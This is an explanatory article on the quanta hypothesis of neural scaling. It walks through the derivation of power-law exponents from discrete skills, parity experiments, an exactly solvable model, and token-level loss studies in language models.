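# Quanta in language models: do capabilities consist of discrete subtasks, and how could these be identified in real data?

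## What are quanta?

According to the quanta hypothesis, the abilities of neural networks, and especially of language models, consist of many separate pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta. A model either has a given quantum or lacks it. It learns the most useful quanta first, and their usefulness falls off along a power law, from a few that help all the time to a very long tail that hardly ever help. Michaud, Liu and colleagues proposed the hypothesis in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) to explain how the average performance of language models can improve smoothly as they grow while some of their abilities seem to appear all at once. The word "quantization" in the title comes from Max Planck's assumption that energy comes in chunks, and is unrelated to the usual machine learning sense of storing a network's numbers at low precision.

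### Loss, gradients and scaling laws

A language model predicts text one token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The cross-entropy loss for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the model assigned that token a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69 nats, and if it assigned 0.01, the loss is 4.6 nats. Researchers usually report the average loss over a large body of text.

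The network's predictions depend on its parameters, which are millions or billions of adjustable numbers. The gradient of the loss lists, for each parameter, how much the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. At every training step, an algorithm computes the gradient on a batch of text and adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower the loss. If a network learns to add numbers or close brackets, it is because doing so lowered its loss, not because the training procedure specified those skills.

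Larger networks, more data and longer training all lower the average loss, and they do so with surprising regularity. For the number of parameters N, the usual form of this scaling law is

L(N) − L_∞ ∝ N^(−α_N).

L_∞ is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The loss above L_∞ is called the reducible loss. The scaling exponent α_N sets how fast the reducible loss falls as the number of parameters grows, and similar laws hold for the amount of data D (exponent α_D) and the number of training steps S (exponent α_S). The exponents are small. Michaud and colleagues measured α_N at about 0.083 on the first six sizes of Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI, so each doubling of the parameters removes about 6% of the loss.

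Single abilities often do not look like this. Larger models sometimes manage tasks at which smaller ones fail completely, though critics attribute part of the apparent jump to how researchers score the tests. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed a better-understood case, the induction head, through the training of 34 transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Attention heads are the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. An induction head looks back for a previous occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If A was followed by B earlier in the text, the next A makes B more likely, whatever A and B are. This takes two heads in successive layers. The first records at each position which token came before it, and the second uses that record to find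 the match.

Single-layer networks never form induction heads. In all the others, the heads appeared abruptly early in training, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Over the same period, the models' advantage from longer context (the gap in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a passage) rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 and stayed there for the rest of training. Olsson and colleagues also looked at single tokens in the opening of the first *Harry Potter* book. The loss on the end of a repeated "Dursleys" fell sharply, but the loss on "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter" rose because every earlier "Mrs" had come before "Dursley".

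Removing the induction heads from small models destroys much of the benefit of context, which is good evidence that the heads cause that benefit. For large models, Olsson and colleagues had only correlations, some of them from about 15 snapshots of a training run. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports that induction heads and better use of context also appeared together in a small transformer trained on an artificial labelling task. The network first chose at random between the two labels in its context, then jumped to 99.99% accuracy as the induction circuit formed.

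Induction heads are unusual because their arrival leaves a visible bump in the average loss. Olsson and colleagues remark that most other abilities, such as arithmetic, would make only a microscopic difference to the loss curve when they emerge. The quanta hypothesis starts from the idea that, if most jumps are too small to see, a smooth scaling law might consist entirely of jumps.

### The three claims

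Michaud and colleagues stated their hypothesis as three conjectures, any one of which could be false while the others hold.

The discreteness claim is that many natural prediction problems break down into a countable set of computations, facts or skills, each of which a model has either learned or not learned. If so, a string of ones and zeros recording which of these a model has learned would completely describe its performance.

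Under the hypothesis, a well-trained network should also learn quanta in order of usefulness, starting with those that lower the loss most. This is a large simplification, because the number of quanta a model has would then determine which ones it has. A bigger model would have all the quanta of a smaller one, plus the next ones in the order. However, this ignores prerequisites, since a network may need to learn a less useful skill before a more useful one that depends on it, as long multiplication depends on addition. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) notes that the hypothesis typically treats skills as independent contributions that add up, and Michaud and colleagues conceded that a hierarchy of dependencies might describe them better.

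The remaining claim is that the frequencies with which the quanta are useful follow a power law. This is a claim about the data as much as the model, and the other two claims do not require it. A network could learn discrete skills strictly in order of usefulness from data that contained only fifty equally common skills, and its loss would then fall along a quite different curve.

Michaud and colleagues define a quantum as an indivisible computational module inside the network. A subtask is the set of predictions in the data that rely on one quantum. For example, when a model continues a numbered list, the quantum would be whatever machinery in the network works out that 8 follows 7, and the subtask would be all the places in the training text where that machinery helps. The subtask's share of all predictions is the quantum's use frequency. Finding a coherent group of predictions in a corpus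 therefore does not show that a single module is responsible for them.

### From use frequencies to scaling exponents

The three claims do not yet give a scaling law. For that, Michaud and colleagues added several simplifying assumptions. Let the kth quantum help on a randomly chosen prediction with probability

p_k = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1), with α > 0.

The constant ζ(α+1) is the sum of k^(−(α+1)) over all k, and it only serves to make the probabilities add up to one. Now assume equal loss reduction: on the predictions that use a quantum, the average loss is b before the model learns it and a afterwards, with the same a and b for every quantum. A model with the first n quanta then has loss a on the predictions it has mastered and loss b on the rest, so that

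L_n = a + (b − a) · (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …).

For large n an integral approximates the sum in the bracket. The integral of k^(−(α+1)) from n to infinity is n^(−α)/α, which gives

L_n − a ≈ (b − a) / (α ζ(α+1)) · n^(−α).

The constant a is the irreducible loss, and the reducible loss falls as a power of the number of quanta learned. The exponent of this power law is smaller by one than the exponent of the frequencies, because the loss depends on all the quanta not yet learned.

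The assumption of equal loss reduction is plainly unrealistic, but the power law still holds, at least approximately, under some alternatives. In an appendix, Michaud and colleagues assume that the loss on quantum k starts at −log p_k, which is higher for rarer quanta, and falls to zero when the quantum is learned. The sum then contains an additional term in n^(−α) log n, so the loss falls somewhat more slowly. With α = 0.5, going from 100 to 10,000 quanta would cut the reducible loss about sixfold, compared with tenfold under the simple formula. If learning instead multiplies the probability of the right token by the same factor for every quantum, the result is again a pure power law.

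If each quantum takes up the same number C of parameters, a network of N parameters has room for about N/C quanta, and the reducible loss falls as N^(−α), so α_N = α. If rarer quanta needed more parameters, adding parameters would make room for fewer of them, and α_N would be less than α.

For data, the assumption is that the network learns a quantum once the training set contains at least τ examples that use it. A set of D examples contains about D·p_k examples of the kth subtask, so the last quantum learned is the one for which D·p_n = τ. Solving for n gives n ∝ (D/τ)^(1/(α+1)). Substituting this into the formula for the loss gives α_D = α/(α+1).

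That argument suits training that goes over a fixed set of data several times. When a model sees each text only once, the number of training steps may be the limit. Michaud and colleagues assume that the gradient towards a quantum is proportional to its frequency p_k, so the time to learn it is proportional to 1/p_k. If the most common quantum takes T steps to learn, the nth most common takes T·n^(α+1), and after S steps the network has learned about (S/T)^(1/(α+1)) quanta. The scaling exponent for loss is the same as for data, α_S = α/(α+1).

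If α = 0.5, a model with a hundred times as many quanta has a tenth of the reducible loss, since 100^(−0.5) = 0.1. A hundred times as many parameters would achieve this if every quantum requires the same capacity. A hundred times as much data multiplies the number of quanta by only 100^(1/1.5), or about 21.5, which leaves about 22% of the reducible loss. If a model needs 100 examples to learn a quantum, one million training examples would be enough for about 245 quanta, and a hundred million for about 5,270. The new quanta are so much rarer than the old ones that most of the additional text consists of examples of things the model can already do.

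The exponents of real models are far smaller than 0.5. With the exponent of 0.083 measured on Pythia, a hundred times as many quanta would still leave 68% of the reducible loss, and cutting that loss tenfold would take about a trillion times as many.

The derivation treats parameters and data as separate bottlenecks, although in practice larger networks also learn more from the same text, as Michaud and colleagues acknowledged. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tested a joint version in which the number of quanta depends on both:

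L(N, U) = E + (A/N + B/U^(1/(1+α)))^α,

where U is the number of distinct training tokens and E, A, B and α are constants to fit. They compared it with the standard "Chinchilla" law, which has one term for parameters and a separate one for data, on 20 combinations of model size (72 million to 1.4 billion parameters) and data (100 to 400 million tokens, used repeatedly). The root-mean-square error was 0.013 for the quanta formula and 0.027 for Chinchilla, which has one more constant to adjust. A variant of the quanta formula with an added constant, for how sharply one bottleneck gives way to the other, brought the error down to 0.008. This speaks for the picture of a single stock of skills that both parameters and data limit, at least for small models short of data. It has little bearing on whether the skills are discrete, because the formula describes only the average loss.

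### Hutter's lookup table

The data exponent α/(α+1) was not new in 2023. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, had looked for the simplest possible learner whose error falls as a power of the amount of data, and found one that only memorises. Items arrive at random from an endless list of "features", each with a fixed label. The learner is a lookup table: it gives the right label for any feature it has seen before and fails on any new one. If feature i has probability θ_i, the chance of an error after n examples is

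E_n = sum over i of θ_i (1 − θ_i)^n,

since an error requires feature i to turn up now without having turned up in the first n draws. The features that matter most in this sum have a probability near 1/n. Much commoner ones are already in the table, and much rarer ones hardly ever come up. When θ_i is proportional to i^(−(α+1)), the error falls as n^(−α/(1+α)).

Other distributions of feature frequencies give different error curves. If m features are equally common, the error shrinks exponentially, as e^(−n/m). If the frequencies fall off exponentially, the error shrinks as 1/n, which is much steeper than anyone observes in large networks. So the long tail in the data produces the shallow power laws.

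Michaud and colleagues call Hutter's work arguably the closest to their own, and *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) treats the two models as the same result. But Hutter considered only the amount of data, while the 2023 paper also derived exponents for parameters and training steps. Hutter's table needs only one example to learn a feature, which makes the error in a single run very noisy, and a threshold well above one example smooths the curve. Michaud and colleagues also applied the idea to trained networks, first with multitask sparse parity, an artificial problem whose subtasks are known in advance, and then with language models. Hutter had called his own model "admittedly totally unrealistic as a Deep Learning model", and his table cannot generalise as a network does when it learns to continue any numbered list.

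Hutter's formula also shows that a power law in the average loss, though compatible with discrete quanta, gives almost no reason to prefer them. Each term θ_i (1 − θ_i)^n declines smoothly with n. In the lookup table, the decline is smooth only because it is averaged over many runs, each of which contains a sudden step. But a learner that improved gradually on every feature, at a rate proportional to the feature's frequency, would have the same sum and therefore the same exponent. A power law may not even require subtasks. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts data exponents from general statistics of text, using a theory that does not involve quanta.

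### One quantum per token, or several

The derivation also assumes that each prediction relies on a single quantum, since otherwise the frequencies p_k would not add up to one. Michaud and colleagues call a token monogenic if predicting it relies on one quantum, and polygenic if it relies on several. The terms come from genetics, where a monogenic trait depends on one gene. The word "Paris" after "The capital of France is" might be mildly polygenic, because some grammatical knowledge makes a place name likely and a particular fact determines which place.

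If the contributions of several quanta to a token add up, the average loss can still follow a power law, because the total reduction in loss is the sum of the reductions from each quantum. This sum no longer holds if the quanta interact, so that one is useless without another.

Polygenic tokens also make the hypothesis harder to test. The loss on a monogenic token should show one clear drop, while the loss on a polygenic token should show several smaller drops at different model sizes or points in training. With enough of these drops, the curve looks the same as gradual improvement. When Michaud and colleagues looked at individual tokens in the Pythia models, most improved at several scales, which they took as a sign that most tokens are polygenic. They acknowledged that this interpretation presupposes the hypothesis, and that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation.

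In the strong version of the hypothesis, models learn everything discretely, which Michaud and colleagues named as probably their riskiest assumption. In the essay *On neural scaling and the quanta hypothesis* (2026), Michaud also gives a weak version, in which models learn only some subtasks discretely. The weak version is much easier to believe, and induction heads alone come close to establishing it, at least for small models. But it also explains less, because some jumps can exist without the scaling law being a sum of jumps. Researchers would then have to measure how much of the improvement comes from discrete learning.

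### What one would expect to see

If discreteness holds, the loss on a monogenic token should stay level, drop within a short stretch of training, and level off again. Researchers need many closely spaced checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, to see this pattern. Tokens of the same subtask should drop together. Because noise can produce a convincing step in a single curve, the drop should also recur when the training is repeated with a different seed, the number that fixes the random choices. Researchers have to examine these runs separately, because sharp drops at slightly different times average out to a gentle slope. A mechanism should also form inside the network at the time of the drop, and disabling it should raise the loss again on that subtask's tokens but not on most others.

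If the claim about order is right, quanta that are used more often should be learned earlier. Under the simplest assumptions, a quantum used a tenth as often takes ten times as many training steps to learn. Runs with different seeds should learn quanta in roughly the same order, and a larger model should have every skill that a smaller model in the same family has. If models regularly learned a rare skill before a common one, that would be evidence against the claim, unless the rare skill reduces the loss much more each time it is used.

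If subtask frequencies follow a power law, plotting them against their rank on logarithmic axes should give a straight line with a slope of −(α+1), where α comes independently from the parameter scaling law. For the Pythia models the slope should be about −1.08. Checking this requires a list of subtasks with their frequencies, which can't be read directly off a corpus. The theory also predicts that the scaling exponents for data and parameters, which researchers can measure without such a list, are related by α_D = α_N/(α_N + 1), while some rival theories predict α_D = α_N. These predictions are hard to tell apart at α_N = 0.083, where the quanta formula gives α_D = 0.077. The published exponents that Michaud and colleagues collected from earlier studies were too messy to settle the matter.

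## Does the theory hold when the subtasks are known?

The subtasks in ordinary text are unknown, so Michaud and colleagues first tested their theory on multitask sparse parity, where they chose the subtasks and their frequencies themselves. If the derivation failed there, it would be unlikely to hold for text.

### Multitask sparse parity

The parity of a group of bits is 0 if it contains an even number of ones and 1 if it contains an odd number. In a sparse parity problem, the input is a string of random bits and the right answer is the parity of a few of them, always in the same positions. The network has to learn these positions from examples. Multitask sparse parity combines many such problems in one dataset. Each input begins with control bits, one for every subtask, and exactly one of them is 1. This bit determines which of the remaining bits, the task bits, count towards the answer.

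In an example with three subtasks and eight task bits, subtask 1 uses the task bits in positions 3, 4 and 6, subtask 2 uses positions 1, 4 and 7, and subtask 3 uses positions 2, 5 and 8. If the control bits are 010 and the task bits are 10110010, the second control bit is on, so the answer depends on positions 1, 4 and 7. These all hold 1, so their sum is odd and the answer is 1. If the control bits were 100, the same task bits would give 0, because positions 3, 4 and 6 hold 1, 1 and 0, whose sum is even. The network receives only the eleven bits and, during training, the answer.

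A network must use all the relevant bits to compute parity, because flipping any one of them flips the answer. If it uses only two of three relevant bits, it does no better than chance. Memorising strings in a lookup table like Hutter's does not help either, because 100 task bits give 2^100 possible strings and the same one would almost never appear twice.

In their main experiment, Michaud and colleagues used 500 subtasks, 100 task bits and subsets of three bits. They set α to 0.4, which makes the frequency of the ith subtask proportional to i^(−1.4). The most common subtask then accounts for about 35% of the examples and the rarest for about one in 17,000. The networks had a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons and trained for 200,000 steps on batches of 20,000 new examples, so a typical batch contained about one example of the rarest subtask. To study the effect of data, the researchers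 instead trained a sufficiently wide network repeatedly on fixed sets of 10,000 to 5 million examples and recorded the lowest test loss it reached.

The loss on each subtask stayed on a plateau and then dropped to nearly zero. The drops came at different times for different subtasks, and the mean loss over all subtasks declined smoothly, roughly as a power law. Similarly, networks solved a given subtask only above a certain network size and amount of training data. Networks that were larger or trained on more data solved more subtasks, roughly in order of frequency.

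The results for network size were noisier than those for data. Michaud and colleagues suspected that a network's random starting parameters influence which subtasks it learns. Their data experiments all used the same seed and network size, so those curves may be cleaner partly because they exclude this variation.

Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, found the same pattern with 64 subtasks of two relevant bits each. The drop in the weighted mean loss was 22.6 times as wide as the drop on the median subtask. More common subtasks tended to be learned earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time. This correlation is strong, but a fair number of subtasks could still have been learned out of order.

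### Where the exponents disagree

The exponents fit less well. With α = 0.4, the loss should fall as a power of the number of training steps, with an exponent α_S of 0.4/1.4, or about 0.29. Michaud and colleagues measured about 0.45. At the measured exponent, ten times as many steps would remove about 65% of the loss, rather than the predicted 48%.

The learning times explain some of this. In the experiment, the time to learn a subtask of frequency p_k grew roughly as p_k^(−0.81) instead of the expected 1/p_k, so a subtask a hundred times rarer took about 42 times as long to learn. Michaud and colleagues attributed the steeper curve to rare subtasks being learned faster than expected. However, with the measured learning times, their derivation predicts an exponent of α/(0.81(α + 1)), or only about 0.35.

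Michaud and colleagues did not explain why rare subtasks were learned faster than expected, but the optimiser is a plausible cause. The assumption of 1/p_k fits plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which changes each parameter in proportion to its gradient. They used the Adam optimiser, which rescales each parameter's step according to the size of its recent gradients. A rare subtask has a small gradient, and rescaling can partly make up for that.

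In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared optimisers in a simplified model where each skill is a direction in parameter space. They trained it on two skills and made the second increasingly rare. The time to learn the second skill grew roughly in inverse proportion to its frequency under SGD, and more slowly under Adam. With an optimiser that uses only the sign of each gradient, the second skill never took more than about twice as long to learn as the first, however rare it was. Large gradients from the common skill determine nearly all the signs at first, and the rare skill's gradients determine them once the common skill has been learned.

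Liu and colleagues also trained a real network with Adam on two parity tasks, one ten times as frequent as the other. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn, which corresponds to p^(−0.3). This deviation is in the same direction as the one in the larger experiment, but its size is different. The optimiser may well explain the exponent of 0.81, but that value could not have been predicted from these results.

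Michaud and colleagues also varied α across 467 training runs and found two more discrepancies. The parameter exponent α_N should equal α, but it was lower than α when α was small and higher when α was large. They suggested that a network's size affects both how much it can hold and how well it trains. The data exponent α_D was well above the predicted α/(α + 1) for small α. They suspected that this was due to early stopping, which means taking the network at the point where its test loss is lowest. They had done nothing to limit overfitting, so the mean test loss could start to rise while the network was still learning rare subtasks. When they also counted the subtasks learned after that point, the number grew approximately as D^(1/(α+1)), as predicted.

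This last result confirms the theory most directly, because it concerns the number of subtasks learned and not just the loss. The errors in the other exponents matter because all of the curves looked like power laws, including those with the wrong exponents. Researchers working with text do not know the subtask frequencies and have to infer them from such curves. Someone who did the same here, using α_S = 0.45, would conclude that α was about 0.82, twice its true value.

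### A model that can be solved exactly

The original derivation assumes that networks learn each subtask in a sudden step. In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) wanted to derive this step from gradient descent, so they simplified the network until they could solve its training equations.

Their model starts with the skills already in place. For every subtask k there is a function g_k that gives the correct parity, written as +1 or −1, when the control bits select that subtask, and 0 otherwise. The output of the model is

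f = a_1 b_1 g_1 + a_2 b_2 g_2 + … + a_N b_N g_N.

Training adjusts only the numbers a_k and b_k. The right output on subtask k is S·g_k, where S is a fixed scale, so the model has mastered the subtask when a_k b_k = S. Nam and colleagues call the product a_k b_k the skill strength R_k. They use squared error as the loss for convenience. Only one of the functions g_k is nonzero on any input, so learning one skill has no effect on the others.

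The two factors a_k and b_k imitate two successive layers of a network. The gradient for a_k is proportional to b_k, and the gradient for b_k is proportional to a_k. If both start out small, both hardly move at first. As either one grows, it speeds up the other. When they start out equal, the skill strength follows

dR_k/dt = 2η p_k R_k (S − R_k),

where η is the learning rate. Growth is slow while R_k is near zero, fastest when R_k is half of S, and slow again as R_k approaches S. The solution is an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

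R_k/S = 1 / (1 + (S/R_k(0) − 1) · e^(−2η p_k S t)).

If a single coefficient c_k replaced the product a_k b_k, the equation would be dc_k/dt = η p_k (S − c_k). The skill would improve fastest at the beginning, with no plateau. So the apparent jump in this model comes from multiplying two layers. But the skill strength still grows continuously from the first step, so "learned or not learned" is an approximation.

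Nam and colleagues describe a regime of stage-like training, in which each skill is nearly learned before the next one starts to rise. This is an approximation that gets worse for rare skills. The frequency p_k appears in the solution only as a multiplier of time, so a skill that is a tenth as common starts to rise ten times later and takes ten times as long to rise. Stage-like training requires very small starting values, and for any given starting value it can only hold for the first few skills. If α is 0.6 and every skill starts at a millionth of its final strength, the equations give clean stages for the first three skills, but from the fourth onwards, the next skill starts to rise before the current one is learned. The scaling law still holds when skills overlap, because it requires only that they all follow the same curve, stretched in time according to their frequency.

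The resulting exponents for training time, data and parameters are the same as in the quanta theory. As in Hutter's table, one example is enough to learn a subtask. Here, this is because g_k already contains the answer.

Nam and colleagues also worked out the best use of a fixed amount of computation C, defined as the number of parameters multiplied by the training time. Extra parameters don't help if the model has no time to learn more skills. Learning the Nth skill takes time proportional to N^(α+1), so at the optimum C is proportional to N^(α+2), and the loss falls as C^(−α/(α+2)). If α is 0.4, ten times the computation lets the model learn about 2.6 times as many skills and reduces the loss by 32%.

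These exponents assume an infinite list of skills. On a finite list, the loss falls faster than the power law because the tail of rare skills ends. Nam and colleagues found that even 50,000 skills were too few to produce the expected exponent when α was 0.1. Michaud and colleagues used only 500 subtasks, which could be another reason why their α_S was high. With 500 subtasks and α = 0.4, the correction derived by Nam and colleagues would raise the exponent from 0.29 to about 0.39 by the time the loss had fallen to a fifth of its initial value. Combined with learning times of p^(−0.81), this is more than enough to reach 0.45, though this is a rough calculation and not a fit to the actual runs. A finite list would also help to explain why α_D was too high for small α, but not why α_N was too low there.

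### Predicting when a real network learns

The solvable model is given the functions g_k, but a real network has to learn which bits matter, and this takes extra time, data and neurons. To account for this, Nam and colleagues added one constant for each of these resources and fitted these constants to networks trained on a single subtask. Learning was about 22 times slower than in the solvable model, and a skill took about 800 examples to learn and occupied about four hidden neurons.

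They then used the same constants to predict the behaviour of networks trained on five subtasks, with 32 task bits, subsets of three bits and α = 0.6. The most common subtask should need a training set of about 1,350 examples, since it makes up 59% of them, and the least common should need about 17,700. The predictions were quite close to the points at which the networks began to learn each subtask, over at least ten runs. This is better evidence than a curve fitted after the fact, because the calibration used only one subtask. But the test is modest, because the theory is about very long tails of subtasks and the frequencies of these five differ only by a factor of 13.

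The shapes of the learning curves matched less well. The networks took longer than predicted to finish learning a subtask because several neurons contribute to each skill and grow at different rates, which makes the end of the rise a sum of several sigmoids. With limited data, the networks switched from failure to success more abruptly than the model predicted. In the model, even a few examples strengthen a skill a little. Nam and colleagues speculate that a few examples of a rare subtask act as noise for a network mostly learning common ones. With few neurons, the outcome varied a lot between runs, and some networks learned a rarer subtask at the expense of a more common one. This slightly violates the claim about order and fits Michaud and colleagues' suspicion about starting parameters.

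Nam and colleagues also trained a transformer on five parity subtasks with α = 0.9. The time it took to reach 5% of full strength on subtask k was proportional to k^(α+1), and therefore to 1/p_k. This agrees with the original theory better than the p^(−0.81) scaling in the larger experiment. But the two measurements are not quite comparable, because this one is for when learning starts on five subtasks, while the larger experiment's is for when learning is almost complete (a loss below 0.1 bits) on up to 500.

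### From parity to text

Multitask sparse parity shows that the proposed mechanism can occur in real networks. Even when nothing in the training setup forces a network to learn the subtasks one at a time, ordinary gradient descent can produce many separate drops in loss that add up to a smooth, roughly power-law decline.

However, the experiment did not test the three claims of the hypothesis equally hard. Michaud and colleagues built the power law of frequencies into the data, so the experiment can't show whether such a distribution occurs naturally. The claim about order could have failed, but it held approximately. Discreteness got a less demanding test, because the researchers did not force the networks to learn in jumps but did choose a problem known for producing them. Even on this problem, the sudden drop in loss may follow a long period of hidden progress in the parameters.

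Text probably doesn't divide into subtasks as neatly as the parity problem does. In the parity problem, a control bit indicates the subtask, every input involves exactly one subtask, and all subtasks are about equally hard. The subtasks are also independent. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) calls this one of the problem's main limitations, since real skills often build on simpler ones. Perhaps the biggest difference is that a language model can benefit from learning part of a subtask. A model that can tell only that the next word is probably a noun already has a lower loss than one that can't, and it can improve further by narrowing down the kind of noun. In a parity problem, a model that uses only two of the three relevant bits does no better than guessing.

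## Does the loss on single tokens fall in steps?

Nobody can label the subtasks of ordinary text in advance, but researchers can record the loss on each token and look for steps. Michaud and colleagues measured these losses on about 10 million tokens from the test set of The Pile, a large public text collection. They used seven Pythia models that had trained on about 300 billion tokens of The Pile. The models ranged from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, excluding the embeddings that convert between tokens and the network's internal numbers.

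### The Pythia models

The mean loss of the six smaller models followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083, but the largest model did not fit the curve. If each token relied on one quantum, and every quantum reduced the loss by the same amount, a histogram of the losses on single tokens would have two peaks, one for tokens whose quantum the model has and one for the rest. Larger models would have more tokens in the low-loss peak.

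The Pythia losses don't look like this, because they have no second peak. Values near zero are by far the most common, and larger models have more of them. Tokens with near-zero loss contribute very little to the mean loss. Most of it comes from tokens with a loss of 5 to 10 bits (one bit is 0.69 nats), which means the model gave them a probability between about 3% and 0.1%.

The missing peak counts against the assumption of equal loss reduction. It is little evidence about discreteness, because tokens differ in how predictable they are both before and after a model learns the relevant skill. Even if the loss on each token fell in a step, combining tokens with different starting and final losses would produce one broad distribution. Some of the loss on badly predicted tokens can't be reduced, since no skill would let a model predict which name a novelist will pick for a new character.

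Michaud and colleagues found that the loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes. On a few tokens it fell abruptly at one size, and on others it declined gradually across the whole range. But seven sizes are not enough to tell these shapes apart with confidence. Neighbouring models differ in size by a factor of about 2.6 on average, so even a gradual improvement between two neighbouring sizes looks like a jump. There was also only one training run per size. If chance produced a convincing step in one of every 100,000 curves, the 10 million curves would contain about 100 such steps. Michaud and colleagues acknowledged that the sharp drops might be noise, and that checking this would take several seeds for each size.

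"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" also followed the four smallest models through 143 checkpoints each. The share of tokens with near-zero loss grew during training much as it did with model size. The scaling exponents for training steps were between 0.037 and 0.06, lower than the 0.077 that the quanta theory predicts from the model-size exponent, α_N = 0.083. In the parity experiment, the exponent for steps was higher than predicted.

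### A sigmoid for every token

In a much larger study, *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) claim that the steps are real and that they explain the scaling law. They report more than 110 training runs at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, with models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens of text. They attribute the power law to differences in when models learn each token, rather than to the optimisation process as a whole or to single tokens that each follow a power law.

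To measure when a model learns a token, they fitted a sigmoid to the token's loss:

ℓ(t) = ℓ_after + Δ / (1 + e^(λ(t − τ))).

Here t is the position on the axis under study, such as the number of training steps. The learning time τ is the point at which half of the drop Δ has taken place. The loss is ℓ_after + Δ long before τ and ℓ_after long after it. λ sets how steep the drop is, and the middle 80% of the drop spans 4.4/λ units of t.

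The rate at which this curve falls forms a bump centred on τ, which Wang and colleagues call the token's learning pulse. Its height is Δλ/4 and its area is Δ. The distribution of learning times over all tokens is the learning-time spectrum, p(τ). Since the mean loss is an average over tokens, its rate of fall is the average of all the pulses. If the pulses have about the same shape, one average pulse g can stand in for each of them, shifted to the right learning time:

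−dL/dt ≈ ∫ p(τ) g(t − τ) dτ.

When the pulses are narrow compared with the range of learning times, the mean loss therefore falls fastest around the most common learning times. If the spectrum declines as τ^(−(α+1)), the reducible loss declines as t^(−α), by the same integration as in the quanta theory.

To track loss over training steps, Wang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens of Chinese and English text, mathematics and code. They recorded the losses on a fixed validation set at successive checkpoints, so each curve shows the loss on one token during the training of one network. They also used two additional runs to compare single tokens across seeds.

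The other two axes required a new training run for every point. For data, they trained a 290-million-parameter model 50 times on between 1 and 35 billion tokens, with a complete learning-rate schedule each time. For model size, they trained 60 models of roughly 400 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens each. They measured size by computation per token, because parameter counts are misleading for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on any one token. They tuned the settings for each scale and used the envelope of the best results. A token's curve therefore joins results from separately trained networks, and has at most 50 points for data and 60 for model size.

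On all three axes, the reconstruction from the spectrum and the average pulse closely matched the measured rate of fall. The spectrum had a long tail that was roughly a power law. On the step axis, Wang and colleagues sorted the tokens into 40 groups by learning time, and the average pulse had nearly the same shape in each group. The shape also differed little across seven categories of text, from general web text to code. In each category, the median drop was within 5% of its overall value and the median steepness within 16%. Timing varied more, with tokens from books, papers and general web text tending to be learned early and those from code last. Tokens that need a long context for a good prediction were learned later than those that need only a few words.

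### What a good fit can show

Fitting a sigmoid assumes that the loss makes a single transition between two levels, whether sudden or gradual. The fit assigns a learning time to every curve, even one without such a transition. For example, if a token's loss falls in two equal steps, at 40% and 60% of training, the best single sigmoid is centred at 50%, when the loss is flat. A token whose loss rises also gets a learning time, because Wang and colleagues allowed Δ to be negative to include forgetting. They describe the sigmoid as a simple way to find the main drop in a noisy curve and don't claim that learning follows it exactly.

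Fitting a sigmoid is reasonable if the aim is to measure when the loss falls. But supporting the claim that learning is stepwise requires showing that a step fits better than a gradual curve. Wang and colleagues did not compare the sigmoid with any other shape. They rejected power laws for single tokens after looking at representative examples.

*Understanding Scaling Laws With Token-Level Analysis* reports nearly the opposite for OLMo-2, an open language model trained for this purpose on several amounts of data. The losses of single tokens were noisy and had no obvious common form, though power laws approximated "a substantial fraction" of them well. A clean power law appeared only in the average over enough tokens. However, a noisy curve that mostly declines may be compatible with both a power law and a shallow sigmoid. A fair test would fit both shapes to the same tokens and compare how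 well they predict held-out checkpoints. Wang and colleagues have published a million token curves and their code, so other researchers could run this test.

Wang and colleagues also don't report how many tokens the sigmoid fits well. Their appendix shows 50 raw curves, five from each tenth of the range of learning times. These are good evidence that localised drops occur throughout training, but they were all selected for a strong signal, so they can't show how common such drops are. The appendix also gives R² values of 0.955 to 0.988 for models with 19 million parameters. Those values measure how well the reconstruction matches the slope of the mean loss, so they don't establish how well the sigmoid fits a typical token.

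A close match to the mean loss is partly guaranteed, because the average of a million fitted curves can be accurate even if every fit is poor, provided the errors don't all go in the same direction. Independent errors of 1 nat would average out to about 0.001 nats. If the fitted curves average to the right mean loss, their slopes also average to roughly the right slope.

The match was less certain to survive when one average pulse replaced all the individual ones. The reconstruction would have failed if late tokens had much smaller drops than early ones, because the loss curve would then have flattened more than expected from the number of tokens at each learning time. So progress on text slows mainly because fewer tokens improve at any one time, not because each improvement gets smaller. This could be true even if every improvement took a fairly long stretch of training, as long as the stretches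 were centred on different times.

The width of the pulses is more informative about discreteness. In the solvable model of Nam and colleagues, they would widen in proportion to the learning time. If every skill starts at a millionth of its final strength, the middle 80% of the rise takes about 32% of the learning time, which is roughly 320 steps for a skill with a learning time of 1,000 steps and 32,000 steps for one with a learning time of 100,000.

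Wang and colleagues found no such growth. The 40 groups had similar pulses despite their different learning times, and in an artificial arithmetic task, the steepness of single drops was not strongly related to when they happened. If this holds for single tokens in real text, late drops are much more abrupt, relative to the length of training so far, than the solvable model predicts, which would be some evidence for discrete learning.

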